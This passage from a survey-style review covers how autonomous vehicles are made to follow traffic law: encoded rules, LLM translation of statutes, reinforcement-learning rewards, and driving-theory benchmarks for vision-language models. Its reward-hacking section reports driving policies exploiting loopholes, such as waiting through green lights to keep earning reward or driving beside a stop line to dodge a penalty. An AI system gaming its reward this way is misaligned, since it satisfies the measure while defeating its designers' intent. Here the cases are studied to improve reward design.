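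Some rules conflict during routine driving. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks seven rules, including a minimum speed and a stop at stop signs. The stop must last one second, which is an engineering choice. The stop-sign rule ranks higher, so the car breaks the minimum-speed rule to stop.

According to *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of simulated driving tests, no single ranking of the rules suits every situation, so its own rankings are only a baseline. Censi and colleagues say that, ideally, national regulations would set the priorities after public debate.

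Traffic law already contains some rules for resolving conflicts between its other rules. In the Netherlands, temporary signs override permanent ones, and the lowest speed limit applies when limits conflict. But the written law doesn't settle every conflict. Drivers making special manoeuvres, such as reversing, must give way to all other traffic, which can conflict with the ordinary priority rules. The Dutch Supreme Court had to decide in 2002 that the special rule prevails.

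### Rules that are hard to write down

The 20 German rules show that an engineer who encoded only "do not cross a solid line" would miss much of the law on that marking. A driver may not cross a solid line to turn left. A driver may cross one that marks the edge of the carriageway, but not to park on the verge beyond a left-hand edge line. Properly stored cargo may stick out over the line if it would otherwise endanger traffic on the right and does not endanger oncoming traffic.

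Vague terms are harder to formalize because more effort does not settle what they mean. Maierhofer and colleagues replace them with numbers. A car is in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead in its lane are travelling at 10 km/h or less, and braking is abrupt if the car decelerates at more than 2 m/s². A "slightly higher speed" is a difference of less than 20 km/h. These thresholds are reasonable, but a court could choose others.

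A small change in an assumption can change a rule greatly. Maierhofer and colleagues define the safe distance as the car's braking distance, minus that of the vehicle ahead, plus the distance the car covers during its reaction time:

d = v² / 2a − vₚ² / 2aₚ + v·t

Here v and a are the car's speed and maximum braking, vₚ and aₚ are those of the vehicle ahead, and t is the reaction time. With both vehicles at 108 km/h, the researchers' braking values and reaction time of 0.3 seconds give a distance of about 11 metres. With a reaction time of one second, the distance would be about 32 metres.

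When the researchers applied their formulas to more than 2,500 recorded human-driven vehicles, only 37% obeyed every rule tested, even with the shorter reaction time. About 63% always kept the safe distance, and 78% kept to the speed rule, which was stricter than the posted limit because it also required drivers to slow down gently for lower limits ahead. A developer could also use these formulas to filter violations out of driving data.

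A cautious threshold does not always keep a car within the law. Police in California once stopped a Google self-driving car for holding up traffic at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety. Dutch law forbids any behaviour that endangers or impedes traffic, even if it breaks no specific rule. No finite list of predicates can cover everything that might count as dangerous.

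Developers also have to do more encoding wherever the law differs. Censi and colleagues propose a base rulebook that developers extend for each jurisdiction. This avoids starting again, but someone must still find and encode every difference. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that hand-written logic takes too much expert labour to cover complex traffic and keep up with changes in the law. They and others have therefore tried to automate the translation of law into formal rules.

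### Automating the translation

The crudest method is to search for sentences that already resemble rules. In *Semi-Automated Synthesis of Driving Rules*, Ortiz Barbosa, Gilpin and Cardenas used a program to flag sentences containing "if", "then" or "because" in driver handbooks from the United States and Australia. The program split each sentence into a condition and a consequence, and the researchers then checked and refined some of the results by hand. The program produced 709 rules but could not process five of the 21 selected handbooks.

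The extracted sentences include some that are not traffic laws, such as a warning that wind can make a car with a trailer jackknife. The method also misses laws that contain none of the three keywords, such as "Do not cross a solid white line."

Zin and colleagues instead asked GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to translate their 20 German rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Their prompt told the model to identify who must do what and under which conditions, describe the road scene in words, and then write the code. People judged 15 of the 20 translations correct. Given worked examples instead of this procedure, the model got 12 right from ordinary text and 11 from a simplified form of English.

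The lead of three rules is too small to show that the procedure is better, and the procedure failed on one rule that both simpler methods got right. In one case, the model working from ordinary text treated a lane for going straight ahead *or* turning left as a lane for doing both at once. All three methods missed the link between a lane too narrow for overtaking and the ban on starting to overtake. With rules such as "stop until the light turns green", the model tended to write a permanent ban, because Prolog has no built-in way to express "until".

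A wrong translation of this kind produces no error message. The computer applies the rule as written, so a person who knows the law has to find the mistake.

### Deriving requirements from Chinese law

Jian and colleagues produce written requirements instead of formulas for each traffic scene. They split four Chinese traffic laws and one national standard into 310 provisions. They describe when each provision applies using a hierarchy of 227 tags for features such as road types, markings, weather and other road users.

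A small language model, Qwen3-8B, decides whether each tag belongs to a provision. The researchers leave the model unchanged but train a short set of numbers for each tag, which they add to the model's input. When a scene has all of a provision's tags, the software retrieves that provision. The model then separates what the car must do from what it must not do, and extracts the required behaviour.

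The first test compared the model's tags with tags people had assigned. It measured recall, the share of correct tags that the model found, and precision, the share of the model's tags that were correct. The F1 score combines the two, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.441 |
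| Ordinary retrieval | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 |
| Jian and colleagues' method | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 |

Without the added training, the model added tags that often go together in real traffic, even when the text did not support them. For example, it added "intersection" to provisions that mentioned traffic lights but not intersections. The software would then retrieve those provisions only at intersections and could miss them where they apply elsewhere. A missing tag, by contrast, makes a provision apply too widely.

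For the second test, the researchers used OnSite, a public collection of 5,897 Chinese traffic scenarios. They divided these into 104,608 segments with 896 different combinations of tags, and wrote the correct requirements for each combination by hand. The pipeline's F1 score was 0.733 for things the car must do and 0.772 for things it must not do. The best alternatives scored 0.364 and 0.390. The paper's headline improvements of 36.9% and 38.2% are the differences between these scores in percentage points.

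The scores are also a rough measure of legal accuracy, because they count matching words. "Yield to vehicles from the left" and "yield to vehicles from the right" share five of six words and would score 0.83, although they give opposite instructions. Counting matching pairs of neighbouring words gave lower scores, 0.592 and 0.675. The pipeline is clearly better than the alternatives, but these figures do not measure how many of its requirements a lawyer would accept.

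Jian and colleagues also used the pipeline to monitor 20 self-driving systems from research institutions at a national competition in China. The 15 scenarios combined real roads with simulated traffic, and the organisers designed them to provoke violations. Experts confirmed the monitor's results. Of the systems, 85% made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, and more than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles. Ordinary driving would probably produce fewer violations, but the trial shows that a monitor can apply derived requirements to a moving car.

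### Official rules in machine-readable form

Developers would have less to translate if governments published traffic law in a form that computers could use. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Needs for Traffic Regulation Data in Automated Driving System Development* sets out requirements for a system that would do this, based on interviews with groups including lawmakers' staff, road agencies and developers. It does not contain encoded rules.

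The data would have to cover state and local statutes, which contain the general rules, including some that no sign displays, such as permission to turn right on red. It would also have to cover the standards each state adopts for signs and markings, often with its own variations. A car also needs to know which signs are on a particular road, but agencies do not always maintain their sign databases well, and some interviewees doubted that anyone could keep a digital record current.

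Court decisions are another gap, because they can change how a law applies without changing its text, and FHWA found no clear way to capture them. The German rules on solid lines come from such decisions. The encoded rules that Maierhofer and colleagues and Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues have put online are useful for research but have no official standing.

### Who interprets the law

A formal rule is a form of instruction because it expresses the law in symbols. A car with a working monitor also passes the earlier test for following a rule, because its driving changes when the sign does. But the monitor depends on the car's perception software. If the cameras miss a "no turn on red" sign, the predicate "sign" is false, and the monitor allows an illegal turn.

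However, the engineer has read the words, decided what they mean and connected them to things on the road, as a learner driver does with a handbook. The car's learned policy may not reflect the rule at all. If someone switched off the monitor, the car would turn on red as before, unless developers had also used the formula to train the policy.

The monitor is equally limited when the law changes. A driver can read about a new sign and recognise it the next day, whereas a monitor needs a new predicate, software to detect the sign and a formula that connects them. A language model can do some of this work, but in the systems of Zin and Jian it interprets the law before the car meets the situation. If applying the law then depends on something the translation did not cover, such as why the vehicle ahead has stopped, the monitor cannot refer back to the statute.

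## Training with rewards and penalties for rule compliance

Developers can also use a formal rule during training, by turning the result of each compliance check into a reward or penalty for reinforcement learning. The policy itself then learns to comply, and it can discover lawful actions that no demonstrator took.

Most research systems make little use of rewards and penalties for rule compliance. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), they are trained to succeed at the driving task and include no explicit check of traffic rules, so it is uncertain whether their manoeuvres are legal.

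### From a rule to a number

At each moment t of a simulated drive, the policy receives a reward r(t). Training adjusts the policy to increase the total over the whole drive, known as the return:

G = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)

To include a traffic rule in the reward, a developer needs a checker that detects violations and a weight that sets the penalty for each one. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) subtract up to 1 when a car crosses the line at a red light and add 0.25 when it reaches the next point on its route.

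Their design follows Gigaflow, a simulator that Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues used to train a policy on 1.6 billion km of driving (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). Both teams draw the weights at random for each simulated car and include them in the policy's input. Some cars therefore run red lights during training, and the others learn to cope with them. For testing, Sisask and colleagues set every weight to its maximum.

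Penalizing a policy for failing to stop at the line gives it no information about how to stop. *MTA-RL* (2026) describes a graded reward based on the distance to the stopping point, which gives the policy feedback as it approaches a traffic light, stop sign or pedestrian. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a reward for correct stops and, to keep the car from becoming too cautious, an equal penalty for unnecessary ones. Distance-based rewards did not make that car stop consistently, so its developers added an imaginary vehicle for it to stop behind.

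Jaeger and colleagues multiply instead of adding:

r(t) = RC(t) × p₁(t) × p₂(t) × … − T

Here RC(t) is the percentage of the route that the car covers at that moment. Each factor p is 1 while the car obeys a rule, such as the speed limit, and lower while the car breaks that rule. If the factor for speeding were 0.5, a car that covered 1% of the route while speeding would earn 0.5 points instead of 1. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and subtracts a final penalty T of 1. A car that runs a red light halfway along the route therefore loses the 50 points it could have earned on the rest of the route, far more than the 1-point penalty.

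### Penalties that are too small or too large

When a developer adds rewards and penalties together, their weights determine whether obeying the law scores higher than breaking it. In an invented example, a car gets 10 points for arriving on time, 7 for arriving late because it waited at a red light, and 0 for never leaving its parking space. If it runs the light and arrives on time, it gets 10 points minus a penalty. The table also includes a half-trained policy that tries to stop at the light but fails on 20% of trips.

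| Penalty for running the light | Runs the light | Always waits | Tries to wait, fails 20% of the time | Stays parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 7.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 100 | −90 | 7 | −12.4 | 0 |

If the penalty for running a red light is 2, running it gives the highest return, so the car learns to break the law. A penalty of 5 makes waiting the best choice. With a penalty of 100, waiting is still best for a car that can do it reliably, but a half-trained car that can't yet do so gets a higher return by staying parked. If it learns to stay parked, it gets no more practice at stopping.

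Waiting at the light earns 7 and running it earns 10 − P, where P is the penalty, so any penalty above 3 makes waiting better. The half-trained policy, which runs the light on 20% of trips, has an average return of 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × (10 − P). This falls below zero, the return for not driving, when P exceeds 38. For a policy that runs the light on only 1% of trips, the limit is 703. A penalty that makes a half-trained policy stop driving may therefore suit one that has already learned to wait at red lights.

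Published rewards have often penalised crashes too lightly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compared the total reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that stays parked. Of the nine published rewards that allowed this comparison, seven gave the crash the higher total. Under all nine, a car could crash as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver and still score at least as well as a parked car, although one of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety hardly applies.

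These rewards are old, but choosing their weights is still difficult. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves. In the example, a developer could start with a penalty of 5 and increase it once the car stops reliably.

### Loopholes in the reward

A policy can also collect reward in ways the designer did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Jaeger and colleagues found a case in an older reward formula that rewards the car at every moment for driving at a recommended speed. At a red light the recommended speed is zero, so a waiting car earns reward continuously. Lights in the CARLA simulator stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and the policy sometimes learned to wait through the green for the next red. Their own formula prevents this because a stationary car earns nothing and the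 total reward for a route is at most 100.

Sisask and colleagues found a loophole in the red-light rule. In the CARLA simulator, the stop line covers only the lane that enters the intersection, so some cars avoided the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and passing beside the line. The researchers attributed about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they examined to this behaviour. They propose a further penalty for driving through the intersection while the light is red.

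The other 84% came mostly from a difference in definitions. Training penalised a car for touching the line on red, whereas CARLA also counts a violation if a car has crossed the line but not fully entered the intersection when the light changes. The reward did not penalise this second case, so the policy was not trained to avoid it.

### Rewarding compliance with the Highway Code

Dagda and colleagues added rewards based on the Highway Code, the UK's official guide to road rules, to imitation learning. They fine-tuned a small vision-language-action model in two stages. In the first, the model learned from about 20,000 CARLA images to copy a demonstrator's throttle and steering. In the second, it proposed four actions for each image, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

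To score an action, the software predicts the car's motion over a short period. A separate vision-language model, which stays unchanged, extracts facts from the image, such as a wet road or a waiting pedestrian. Logic software uses these facts to decide which of three checks apply:

- The speed check sets thresholds for the road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility, and the car must stay below the lowest. With thresholds of 50, 40, 30 and 60 km/h, for example, the limit would be 30.
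- The distance check multiplies the normal stopping distance by the largest of several factors for conditions such as traffic and the road surface.
- The priority check covers pedestrians and cyclists at certain crossings, and pedestrians crossing a road that the car is turning into. The car must begin to slow down for them.

Each check scores +1 if the action obeys the rule, −1 if it breaks it and 0 if the rule does not apply. The full reward is:

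R = (sum of scores) / n + 0.05 × (rules obeyed) / n − ‖a − a\*‖²

Here n is the number of rules that apply, a is the proposed action and a\* is the demonstrator's action. The last term penalises proposed actions that differ from the demonstrator's.

Suppose the speed and priority checks apply, and the demonstrator drives past a waiting pedestrian with the throttle at 0.4. If the policy copies this, it obeys the speed rule but breaks the priority rule, so the two scores cancel out and it receives only the bonus of 0.05 × 1/2 = 0.025. If it releases the throttle and slows down, it obeys both rules and its reward is 1 + 0.05 − 0.4² = 0.89. Training therefore favours slowing down, even though the demonstrator did not.

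The formula gives all three rules equal weight, unlike a rulebook, which ranks them. Failing to slow for a child at a crossing lowers the reward as much as following another car slightly too closely. Averaging also makes each rule count for less when more apply. One violation lowers the reward by 2.05 if only one rule applies, but by about 0.68 if three apply.

The team tested the model on about 3,600 images not used in training. The table gives the results for the best of three versions of the reinforcement learning method.

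| Check | Pass rate after imitation | Pass rate after adding rule rewards |
|---|---|---|
| All checks together | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| Priority for pedestrians and cyclists | 0% | 100% |
| Safe speed on icy roads | 43.6% | 100% |
| Safe following distance | 75–87%, depending on conditions | About 2–4 points higher |

After imitation training, the system failed to give priority every time the rule applied, but the overall pass rate did not show this. Only about 7% of all results were violations, so the priority rule can have applied in at most about 7% of results.

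Following distance barely improved, which Dagda and colleagues attribute to the need to adjust continuously to the vehicle ahead and to changing conditions. Slowing for a pedestrian is a simpler response to a visible cue.

### How much the Highway Code result proves

Human lawbreaking cannot explain the model's failures after imitation, because the demonstrator was a computer program. Dagda and colleagues say the program reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead, but acknowledge that it did not always follow the rules. It may not have slowed for pedestrians waiting to cross. If so, the rewards taught the model a behavior missing from its demonstrations.

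However, the test was open-loop and used only simulated images. The same checker supplied the training rewards and the test scores, so any mistake would affect both. If the vision-language model overlooked a pedestrian, for example, driving past that pedestrian would not count as a violation. A car can also pass the priority check by beginning to slow, even if it doesn't let anyone cross.

The result on icy roads needs particular caution. Dagda and colleagues list only clear and rainy weather among the recording conditions, so the vision-language model may have mislabelled some wet roads as icy. The driving model would then have learned to slow down where the checker reported ice, which is useful only if those reports are right.

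The reward has no term for making progress, and a stationary car would pass all three checks. Only the penalty for departing from the demonstrator discourages the model from stopping everywhere. When driving straight, the best version braked 38.7% of the time, compared with about 30% for the other two. This may be appropriate caution, but only a closed-loop test could show whether the car would hold up traffic. The average throttle error relative to the demonstrator fell from 47% to 19%, which is some evidence against excessive braking.

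It is unclear how much of that improvement came from the rule rewards, because the second stage also trained the model to copy the demonstrator better, which it had done poorly after the first stage. The researchers retrained the model several times, removing one rule from the reward each time, but never all three at once. Priority violations rose from 0% to 6.1% without the priority rule, but they also rose to 5.4% without the speed rule and 4.4% without the distance rule, so the priority reward does not fully explain the improvement.

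### Rules that the reward omits

Three checks cover very little of the Highway Code. If a reward omits a rule, the system receives no direct penalty for breaking it, as Knox and colleagues warn, and may even earn a higher reward. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that nuPlan, a widely used driving test, does not penalise red-light violations but does penalise hard braking and strongly rewards progress. A planner can therefore raise its score by running a red light.

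A policy may still learn a rule omitted from the reward if breaking it leads to collisions or delays. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) rewarded simulated cars mainly for reaching a destination quickly without colliding or leaving the road. At intersections, each car received a number representing the state of its traffic signal, but no indication of what it meant. The cars still learned to stop for some signals and go for others. They violated signals less often when their sensors were less reliable or when there was more traffic, since a car alone at an intersection did not need the signal.

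The cars developed other orderly behaviors. At an intersection based on a real one, cars that arrived first left first about 85% of the time. Cars kept a safe distance about 98% of the time, slightly less often than human drivers by the same measure.

However, these habits may not match any country's law. Pal and colleagues matched the signal numbers to red, yellow and green only after training, by watching what the cars did. On a simulated highway, faster cars settled on the right, although countries that drive on the right normally reserve that side for slower traffic. Either arrangement keeps traffic moving, so a policy cannot learn which one the law requires just by avoiding collisions. The same is true of which side of the road to drive on, which matters when a policy is used in another country.

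### Lawful habits in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues tested more directly what happens when rewards omit some traffic rules, using a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy their system. They trained policies by self-play, without recordings of human driving. The rewards covered progress, collisions, red lights, smooth driving and staying aligned with the lane, but not yielding at stop lines or to pedestrians.

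The system learned to turn from the correct lane without a specific reward for doing so. When the car started in the wrong lane, it changed lanes before turning in 127 of 128 scenarios. This was probably easier to learn than it sounds, because the training routes followed a map of legal connections between lanes.

The policy did not learn what stop lines mean. The map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and the researchers wanted cars to give way at both but stop only when necessary. In 63 scenarios, one car approached on a main road and another from a side road with a stop line. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, although the line requires the car on the side road to do so. Hiding the lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one scenario, so the policy was not following the rule by the earlier test, which is whether the driving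 changes when the sign changes.

The policy's behaviour at CARLA's stop signs resembles that of McKelvie's drivers. In 62% of the 117 violations the researchers watched, there was no other vehicle to give way to. In another 24%, the car stopped for a vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. A policy can therefore acquire the human habit of stopping only when something is coming, even if it doesn't learn by copying human drivers.

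The results at crosswalks were also mixed. When a pedestrian was waiting at the roadside, the policy stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it yielded in 85% of cases, usually by driving behind them. It stopped before the crosswalk in only 14% of cases and drove across in front of the pedestrian in 15%. This behaviour helps to avoid collisions, but the policy had little incentive to stop for a person waiting at the kerb, who was not in the car's way.

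### More rewards or some human data

Developers still need to specify rules when they train systems in more varied traffic. In *SHRED*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained cars, cyclists and pedestrians together by self-play and doubled a car's collision penalty if it hit a pedestrian. Their system outscored the other planners in their comparison on a test of difficult interactions, but they warn that it may not learn right-of-way conventions and traffic rules missing from the rewards.

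Sisask and colleagues suggest a penalty for driving past pedestrians who are waiting to cross. Yielding at a stop line is harder to reward, because they have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has yielded. Developers must define a violation before they can penalise it, so training with rewards and penalties shares some of the difficulties of writing formal rules.

A small amount of human driving data can fill some gaps in training with rewards and penalties. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) trained a driving policy through self-play, rewarding it only for reaching its goals and penalising it for collisions and leaving the road. The researchers then trained a second policy to imitate 30 minutes of human driving and penalised the self-play policy for departing from it. In simulation among recorded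 human traffic, the self-play policy was at fault for a collision in 0.7% of drives, down from 2.1%. Videos also showed the cars yielding more at intersections and keeping longer following distances.

The study did not measure compliance with traffic law. Human data can teach customs that are hard to define in a reward, but the penalty for departing from human behaviour applies to lawful departures too. If most recorded drivers rolled through a stop sign, the penalty would discourage the car from stopping there.

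## Testing whether models know the traffic code

Formal rules and rewards depend on an engineer who has read the law. A vision-language model might learn some of the law directly from its training data, since the web text may include driver handbooks and practice tests. Several research teams have therefore given such models the kind of written test that learner drivers take. Two of the teams also checked whether preparing a model for the test improved its driving.

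### Questions from 51 handbooks

Wei and colleagues built a test called DriveQA from the 51 official US handbooks. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write multiple-choice questions from the handbooks. People then checked the questions against the handbooks and discarded ambiguous ones. The text part has about 26,000 questions of 19 types. The researchers say that people can answer all of them correctly after training.

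Each model first answered directly, then with a prompt to reason step by step, and then with both that prompt and relevant passages retrieved from the handbooks. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the smaller models on DriveQA questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The number after a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

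| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | With retrieval added | With fine-tuning added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 (2) | 44.2 | 52.8 | 56.6 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3.2 (3) | 50.9 | 48.9 | 64.2 | 82.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8) | 69.8 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1 (8) | 55.9 | 56.2 | 60.8 | 87.6 |
| Gemma-2 (9) | 71.0 | 72.2 | 76.9 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 92.0 | – |

The average US pass mark is 79%. None of the small models reached it with retrieval, but all except the smallest did after fine-tuning. GPT-4o scored well above both the pass mark and the 77.9% that licensed drivers averaged in the 2011 insurance survey. However, it had generated the questions from the same handbooks it could consult during the test, so its score partly reflects how well it finds an answer in a text.

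Speed and distance limits were among the hardest topics. GPT-4o got 76.7% of these questions right, compared with 97.3% of those on right of way and lane choice at intersections. Wei and colleagues blame weak numerical reasoning. Differences between states may add to the difficulty, because a retrieved passage can give another state's limit.

The wrong options also made the test easier. When the researchers used more plausible ones in a set of 1,249 questions, GPT-4o's score fell to 78.9% and Llama-3.1's direct-answer score fell from 55.9% to 39.9%. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) found that three models answered 45% to 49% of questions about driving scenes correctly without seeing the picture, partly by choosing cautious actions such as slowing down.

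Fine-tuning raised Llama-3.2's accuracy by almost 19 points, but its explanations became less similar to the reference explanations. Their similarity score fell from 0.40 to 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match. Wei and colleagues suspect that the model had adapted too closely to the training examples. But the score mainly measures shared wording, so it may have fallen only because the model phrased its reasons differently. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) warns that such measures reward a model for matching the reference text, regardless of the quality of its answer.

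### Intersections in pictures

The second part of DriveQA has 448,000 questions about 68,000 images, mostly from the CARLA simulator. The researchers added 220 types of US road sign to the simulator. They also placed cars of different colours at intersections so that they could identify each car by its colour in questions about right of way.

GPT-4o identified 94% to 95% of the signs but answered only 51% to 60% of the intersection questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. It had scored 97.3% on written questions about intersections. The comparison is inexact because the questions differ and retrieval helped the model on the written ones. Still, the gap of about 40 points suggests the model knew many of the rules but often could not work out from the picture how they applied.

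The difference in scores between camera angles supports this explanation. At crossroads, GPT-4o scored 59.1% with a view from above and 50.5% with a view from the front. The right-of-way rules are the same in both views, but the positions of the cars are easier to judge from above.

Fine-tuning on similar pictures raised the accuracy of Mini-InternVL, a model with only 2 billion parameters, from 26.0% to 74.3% on crossroads seen from the front, well above GPT-4o. Some of what it learned about signs carried over to 1,303 photographs of real streets, where its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 68.6%. GPT-4o scored 84.7% on those photographs without fine-tuning.

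### Existing test questions from 15 countries

Lu and colleagues built the Intelligent Driving Knowledge Base (IDKB) from existing driving-test questions, 206 handbooks and legal documents, and pictures of road signs in the CARLA simulator. The dataset covers 15 countries and nine languages. It contains about a million items, partly because the team used GPT-4o to create reworded versions of the test questions.

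Lu and colleagues tested 15 models without giving them a handbook. GPT-4o did best, but got only 53% of the multiple-choice theory questions right, compared with 87% of the sign questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 41% on theory and 85% on signs. The researchers conclude that models have a basic understanding of signs but a much weaker grasp of laws and driving technique.

GPT-4o scored 53% on IDKB and 92% on DriveQA, but the two tests are very different. IDKB includes questions in several languages and questions with more than one right answer, where a partly correct answer gets no credit. On those, GPT-4o scored 40%. Whether a model passes a driving test depends heavily on the test and on whether the model can consult the handbook.

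The 13 open models, which others can download, scored between 10% and 18% on the theory questions. Random guessing among six options would get about 17% of single-answer questions right, and most of these models scored lower. Ignorance of the law cannot explain a score below chance, so other faults, such as a bias towards certain answers, must have contributed.

Fine-tuning on IDKB improved the four open models that Lu and colleagues selected. The best of them, XComposer2, improved from 14% to 51% on theory and from 62% to 81% on signs. Its theory score is still too low to pass most theory tests. The gain may be overstated if reworded versions of the same question appeared in both the training set and the test set.

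### Several rules at once

*DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can apply two traffic rules together, which can be hard even for a learner who knows each rule separately. Its roughly 70,000 multiple-choice questions are based on traffic codes and driving manuals from five countries. The researchers split these texts into single rules and labelled each by the action it concerns and whether it permits, requires or forbids that action. Software then paired rules about the same action, and a language model rejected pairs that could not apply at the same time and place.

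Some pairs concern fixed features such as signs, some concern other road users, and some concern both. The hardest questions involve conflicts, where one rule requires what another forbids or two speed rules cannot both be met. For example, a driver cannot obey both a minimum speed of 110 km/h on an expressway and a maximum of 30 km/h in thick fog. In each question, the model sees four images of the scene in CARLA and chooses one of four actions.

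| Model | One rule | Two rules: fixed features | Two rules: road users | Two rules: one of each | Two rules in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 pro | 86.9 | 83.7 | 72.1 | 69.8 | 44.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.8 | 82.2 | 71.0 | 69.6 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7 | 77.2 | 70.3 | 68.0 | 43.1 |
| GLM-4.5V | 80.4 | 78.5 | 69.5 | 68.2 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-VL (8) | 72.5 | 66.6 | 63.8 | 55.4 | 35.0 |

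The figures are percentages of correct answers. Thirty human drivers answered 100 questions at each level and scored above 98%. All the models in the table date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the scores do not show what current models can do.

Poor vision explains little of the models' difficulty with conflicts. When the researchers replaced the images with written descriptions, GPT-5 pro's score on conflicts rose only from 44.2% to 47.4%. Adding more rules made the task harder, and with five rules in a scene, GPT-5 pro's score on conflicts fell to 34.8%.

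Retrieval did not help much. With step-by-step reasoning and passages from the traffic codes, Qwen3-VL's score on questions about conflicting rules rose from 35.0% to 40.9%. Fine-tuning on DriveCombo raised it to 60.2%. A likely reason is that thousands of worked answers show which rule the question writers prefer when two conflict, which a passage about one rule seldom explains.

Those writers resolved conflicts with a single order of priority: pedestrians' safety, emergency vehicles, people directing traffic, traffic lights, signs and road markings. Ma and colleagues cite Chinese law for this order, but the questions also cover the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia. A model could therefore lose marks for an answer that a court in one of those countries would accept. The human drivers' high scores suggest that this seldom happened, since drivers would also have lost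 marks if the order had often clashed with ordinary judgement.

The question-writing process had other weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions and checked them with GPT-5 pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all three were among the models tested. Human experts reviewed only 5% of the accepted questions. One worked example in the instructions to Claude, in which an ambulance approaches from behind, has the wrong answer. The answer marked correct is to maintain speed, but the accompanying explanation calls for pulling over.

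Such errors are a general risk with machine-written questions about law. *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models via Knowledge Graph-Guided Multi-Task Pre-training* (2026) describes models trained on machine-written questions about German traffic law. No legal expert had validated the questions, and the paper cautions that automatic filtering does not guarantee that they are correct.

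### Whether study improves driving

Wei and colleagues also tested whether training on DriveQA helped models predict a driver's path. They fine-tuned two models on DriveQA alone and evaluated them on nuScenes, a public collection of real driving recordings. For each scene, the model predicted the car's position one, two and three seconds later. The path error is the distance in metres between the predicted and recorded positions.

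| Model | Training | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5 | None added | 1.66 | 3.36 | 4.15 | 3.06 |
| InternVL-2.5 | DriveQA | 1.30 | 3.08 | 3.73 | 2.71 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | None added | 1.49 | 3.38 | 4.09 | 2.98 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | DriveQA | 1.30 | 3.46 | 3.98 | 2.91 |

InternVL's average error fell by 11%, while LLaVA's fell by only 2% and its error at two seconds rose. Ma and colleagues report an average error of 3.24 metres for LLaVA without extra training, 0.26 metres more than Wei's figure for the same model. This difference is larger than the 0.07 metres by which extra training reduced LLaVA's error.

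Training on DriveCombo appeared to help more. Ma and colleagues report average errors of 2.53 metres for InternVL and 2.68 for LLaVA, an improvement of 17.3% over the untrained models. However, their figures for the three time points average 2.62 and 2.83 metres, which would make the improvements about 14% and 13%.

It is also unclear whether the rules caused these gains. Fine-tuning gave the models practice with images of roads as well as knowledge of the law. Researchers could separate the two by fine-tuning a model on the same images with questions about something else, such as the colours of the cars.

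### Why path error does not measure legality

A planned path can be close to the recorded one and still break the law. If the recorded driver stopped exactly at the line for a red light, a path that ends one metre past the line is illegal, but its error of one metre is smaller than the three-metre error of a legal path that ends three metres short.

Obeying the law increases the path error if the recorded driver broke it, just as it increases the loss in imitation learning. In another invented example, the driver is doing 60 km/h where the limit is 50. A car that keeps to the limit would be 2.8 metres behind after one second, 5.6 after two and 8.3 after three. Its average error would be 5.6 metres, about twice that of either model in the table, while a car that copied the speeding exactly would have no error. A model that learned the speed limit from a handbook and obeyed it could therefore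 score worse than one that copied the driver.

nuScenes also contains few situations where knowing the rules matters. Wei and colleagues describe its recordings as generally uneventful, with few signs. Smirnova and colleagues point out that open-loop tests of this kind cannot detect violations.

Even a closed-loop score can miss violations of rules it does not specifically check. Smirnova and colleagues ranked nine planners by a conventional driving score and by their pass rates on the 34-sign test. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.20, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Collision rates predicted sign results better overall, with planners that crashed less usually passing more often. But collision rates were almost unrelated to success with no-entry signs and banned turns, because a car can drive the wrong way down an empty street without hitting anything.

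### Study with and without driving data

In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues compared the F1 scores of four versions of InternVL-2.5 on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes labelled with the appropriate action and the reasons for it. This comes closer than path error to testing a driver's judgement, although the model still does not drive.

| Fine-tuning | Actions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
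| None | 0.554 | 0.222 |
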